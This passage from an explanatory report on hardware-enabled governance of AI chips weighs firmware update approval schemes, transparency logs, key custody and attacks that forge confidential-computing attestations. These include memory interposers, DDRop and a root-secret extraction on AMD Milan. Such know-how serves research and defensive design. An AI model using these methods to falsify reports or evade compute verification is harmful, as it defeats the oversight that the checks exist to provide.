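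A designer could get around that by requiring each update to come with a proof that it contains no forbidden leak. The fixed layer would contain a small proof checker and a permanent definition of a forbidden leak, and would accept only code with a valid proof. Computer scientists call this proof-carrying code. Whoever wants the update has to write the proof, and Claude's proofs for open-source libraries in 2026 suggest that this is becoming much easier. That weakens part of the objection, which dates from April 2025.

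It doesn't help with the definition. Suppose the fixed layer forbids any update that makes the device send out usage data. The approvers could instead require a monthly licence, and a government could issue licences only to owners who hand over their usage data themselves. The device would send nothing and the proof would be valid, but the owner would still be reporting to the government. Petrie and colleagues also point out that the people with power over the rules might decline to limit themselves.

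They conclude that the best way to keep the spirit of Dalrymple's idea is to build devices that only verify and have no mechanism for forcing updates. The owner would decide whether to install new firmware.

An inward-pointing data diode prevents phoning home over that link, however that term is defined. Policies that change every ten minutes would then mainly threaten availability. But a device that sends reports needs an outgoing link, which makes fast policy changes dangerous again. A verifier who could set a new threshold every ten minutes could pin down a training total with twenty questions in under three and a half hours. Dalrymple wants policies disclosed, so the owner would probably notice, though perhaps too late.

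### An urgent patch and a government order

Suppose researchers discover that a specially written message can make the guarantee processor reveal part of its memory. Under Dalrymple's plan, the approvers could distribute a fix within minutes, provided the flaw was in code they could update. If the flaw was in the fixed layer, nobody could repair it, and the owner would have to isolate or replace the device. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge the same drawback for any permanent fallback version.

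The owner of a verify-only device could read a patch before installing it, and would have a strong reason to install it quickly if the flaw put its own secrets at risk. It would have much less reason to install a patch for a flaw that let it understate its computing. The verifier can respond by rejecting reports from the old firmware, since each report includes the version that produced it. This works only if the owner can't forge the version number.

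A government might order the device's maker to add a daily report of power use, perhaps under the broad wording of a law like the proposed Chip Security Act. A fixed layer would block the update if its definition of phoning home covered power readings. If it didn't, the owner would have to rely on approvers outside that government's control to withhold their signatures.

The owner of a verify-only device could refuse the update and keep the old version. Aarne and Petrie say that users would always know what they were verifying and could refuse an illegal demand. This protects a foreign owner fairly well. An owner in the country making the demand might still have to comply, but would at least know about the reporting.

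Making updates voluntary protects the owner less when one update combines a security fix with reporting that the maker was ordered to add. If version 1.3 fixes a serious vulnerability and also adds the power report, the owner has to choose between a known weakness and unwanted reporting. Once the owner installs the update, rollback protection prevents a return to the earlier version. An agreement could require the maker to release security fixes separately, with no change to what the device reports. It would also need to authorize an independent group to sign such a fix if the maker refused, because the owner could write a patch but couldn't sign it.

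### Approval by several states

Petrie and Aarne suggest that a device accept an update only if k of n named parties have signed it. The device hashes the new firmware, checks each signature against a stored list of public keys, ignores duplicates, and installs the update if at least k signatures are valid. A spying update then needs k willing or compromised signers, but n − k + 1 parties can block a security patch. With five signers, the trade-off looks like this:

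| Signatures required | Signers needed for a spying update | Signers who can block a patch |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Any 4 |
| 3 | 3 | Any 3 |
| 4 | 4 | Any 2 |
| 5 | 5 | Any 1 |

Aarne and Petrie's basic plan is close to the last row. A small group of major states would all have to sign each firmware version, which would expire after perhaps three months. If they couldn't agree on a replacement, some fraction of them could extend the current version so that the chips didn't all lock down. Requiring unanimity protects best against abuse, but Aarne and Petrie worry that a state could find a way to defeat everyone's devices and then refuse to sign the fix.

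The number of signatures can be misleading. If the chipmaker, a regulator and a standards body are all in the United States, one secret order might reach three of the five signers. A Chinese owner needs to know how many governments would have to cooperate, and allied intelligence agencies might do so willingly.

The power to change the list of signers also needs protection. Petrie and Aarne would let an update change who can approve later updates, so a bare majority could use one update to remove all the other signers. They suggest requiring more signatures for major changes than for small adjustments to a setting. An owner would want the highest threshold for changes to the signer list and to anything that affects outgoing reports.

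The simplest protection is to make the owner one of the required signers. Nobody could then install firmware without the owner's consent, and the owner still couldn't install its own firmware because it would lack the other signatures. Baker and colleagues recommend a similar check on enforcement, in which several parties must approve any action that restricts chips.

### Public logs, owner's builds and waiting periods

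A group of signers could still approve a secret version for a single customer. A transparency log makes this much harder. It is a public list of the hashes of all firmware releases, and its operator can add entries but can't remove or alter old ones without detection. The procedure would be roughly as follows:

1. The maker submits the hash of a new release, and the operator adds it to the log.
2. The operator combines all the entries into a tree of hashes, so that a single hash at the top depends on every entry.
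3. Independent witnesses check that the new tree extends the old one, then sign the top hash.
4. The update comes with a short proof that its hash is in the tree. The device checks this proof and the witnesses' signatures before installing anything.

For a log of a million releases, the proof contains about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, and can arrive through a data diode with the firmware. The witnesses prevent the operator from showing one log to the target and another to everyone else.

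The log shows that a release exists but not what it does. To learn that, the owner needs the source code and a reproducible build, whose hash it can compare with the one in the log. Anyone who read the code carefully could then spot an update aimed at certain serial numbers. Owners can't do this check on firmware whose source is secret, such as the Management Engine's.

Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each signer's private key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs, mainly so that a state couldn't secretly approve two conflicting versions. This could also support the log, because if signers had to publish those numbers, a missing number would reveal an undisclosed signature.

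The device could block the installation of a release until it had been in the log for, say, 30 days. That would give outside experts a reasonable chance to read the code and find a hidden function, but it would also give attackers 30 days to exploit the flaw that a patch reveals. If the verifier agreed to wait, an owner could disconnect the device during that period and store its reports for later. A month's delay is probably tolerable for most governance reports, but it would defeat the purpose of an emergency policy. And if policies changed every ten minutes, there could be 52,560 a year, far more than people could review. Only changes in a very restricted form, such as a new value within an agreed range, could safely skip the wait.

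### Data that firmware cannot reach

Approval rules matter less if the updatable firmware never has access to the most sensitive data. A power sensor with no connection to memory can't read model weights, no matter who signs its next update. Baker and colleagues' external sensors and network taps have this advantage to different degrees, although a tap on unencrypted traffic can still expose a lot of data.

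A fixed circuit on the chip could hash the contents of memory and pass only the hashes to the updatable processor. No future update could then inspect the data directly. This would give the verifier less flexibility, but it is the main attraction for an owner who fears spying.

Existing chips prevent their own firmware from reading some secrets. Intel says that its engine's boot ROM reads certain keys at startup and then locks the fuses that hold them until the next reset. The engine's firmware can use some keys for encryption without reading their values. This kind of barrier has to be correct when the chip leaves the factory. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) report that AMD's Milan, an older generation of server processors, protected its secret fuses against reading but not properly against writing. They used this flaw to extract a secret that was supposed to stay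 inside the chip.

### Who makes and keeps the keys

The private key that signs firmware is usually kept in a hardware security module, a sealed device that signs with the key but doesn't reveal it. Intel keeps its engine's signing keys in such a module at a secured site and changes them with each major generation. The module makes theft harder, but it will sign whatever its authorised operators submit, including an update they are legally ordered to produce. The public key built into a chip has to last as long as the chip, so Petrie and Aarne recommend signature schemes that could resist quantum computers.

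Each chip also has its own secret keys, which it uses to sign reports and protect data. Intel says it generates the engine's master keys at a central facility, encrypts them, and sends them to assembly plants to be programmed into the chips. A buyer cannot confirm that nobody kept a copy. *AMD SEV-SNP (2026)*, a guide to AMD's confidential computing, states that users have to trust that AMD put no backdoors in the silicon, keeps its root keys safe and distributes authentic certificates.

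It would be better for each guarantee processor to generate its own private key and for the factory to certify only the public key. No copy of the private key would then exist outside the device unless the device leaked it, for example through its signatures. A dishonest maker could still certify a key pair of its own and use it to create a counterfeit guarantee processor in software. If the devices in a cluster encrypt model weights for each other, a counterfeit that could reach the network might receive those weights. The owner could prevent this by recording each device's public key on arrival and allowing the devices to communicate only with others on that list.

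### Attacks on confidential computing

Much of the protection described above depends on a signed report correctly identifying the running firmware. Attacks on Intel and AMD processors in 2025 and 2026 have made such reports harder to trust.

*TEE Anchor (2026)* summarises two physical attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. Both use an interposer, a small circuit board between a memory module and its slot. They work because the processor always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way, which reveals patterns. Fixing this requires new hardware. SC Media reported that TEE.fail could yield the keys that sign attestations and could undermine Nvidia's confidential computing for GPUs, and that neither Intel nor AMD planned a fix.

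In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) described an interposer with $159 worth of parts that makes a server's memory discard new data, so the processor keeps using old data as if it were current. On Intel's system, the researchers made a protected program with a backdoor produce a valid attestation that identified it as a trusted program. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that the attacker must already control the server's software but needs only brief physical access.

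Shen and Qin's attack needs no physical access. AMD gives each firmware version its own signing secret by hashing a root secret repeatedly:

secret for version v − 1 = H(secret for version v)

Anyone with the secret for version 5 can calculate those for versions 4 and below, but can't reverse the hash to get version 6. Old, compromised firmware therefore shouldn't be able to impersonate a newer version. Shen and Qin extracted the root secret, which let them calculate the secret for every version and forge a report of any firmware. Their experiments covered only the Milan generation. In November, The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reported further attacks on AMD's system, one of which also allows forged attestations.

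A genuine attestation can also mislead users. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on an attack in which a user verifies a legitimate server, but the attacker then diverts the user's data to a compromised one. Sardar's team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack.

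The physical attacks probably hurt the verifier more than the owner. An owner who runs its own data centre has the access needed to attach an interposer and falsify reports, while a foreign spy would first have to get inside. De Meulemeester and colleagues list ways a spy could gain access, including dishonest technicians, tampering during delivery, and governments that compel access. An owner who rents chips in someone else's data centre is much more exposed. *TEE Anchor* proposes having the machine's operator vouch for it, which helps only if the user trusts that operator.

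A finished flexHEG enclosure would make an interposer much harder to attach, but it wouldn't stop a software-only attack. Until designers close these gaps, a device could report approved firmware while running something else. An owner would be wise to keep its gateway and physical limits on outgoing data in place even when every signature is valid.
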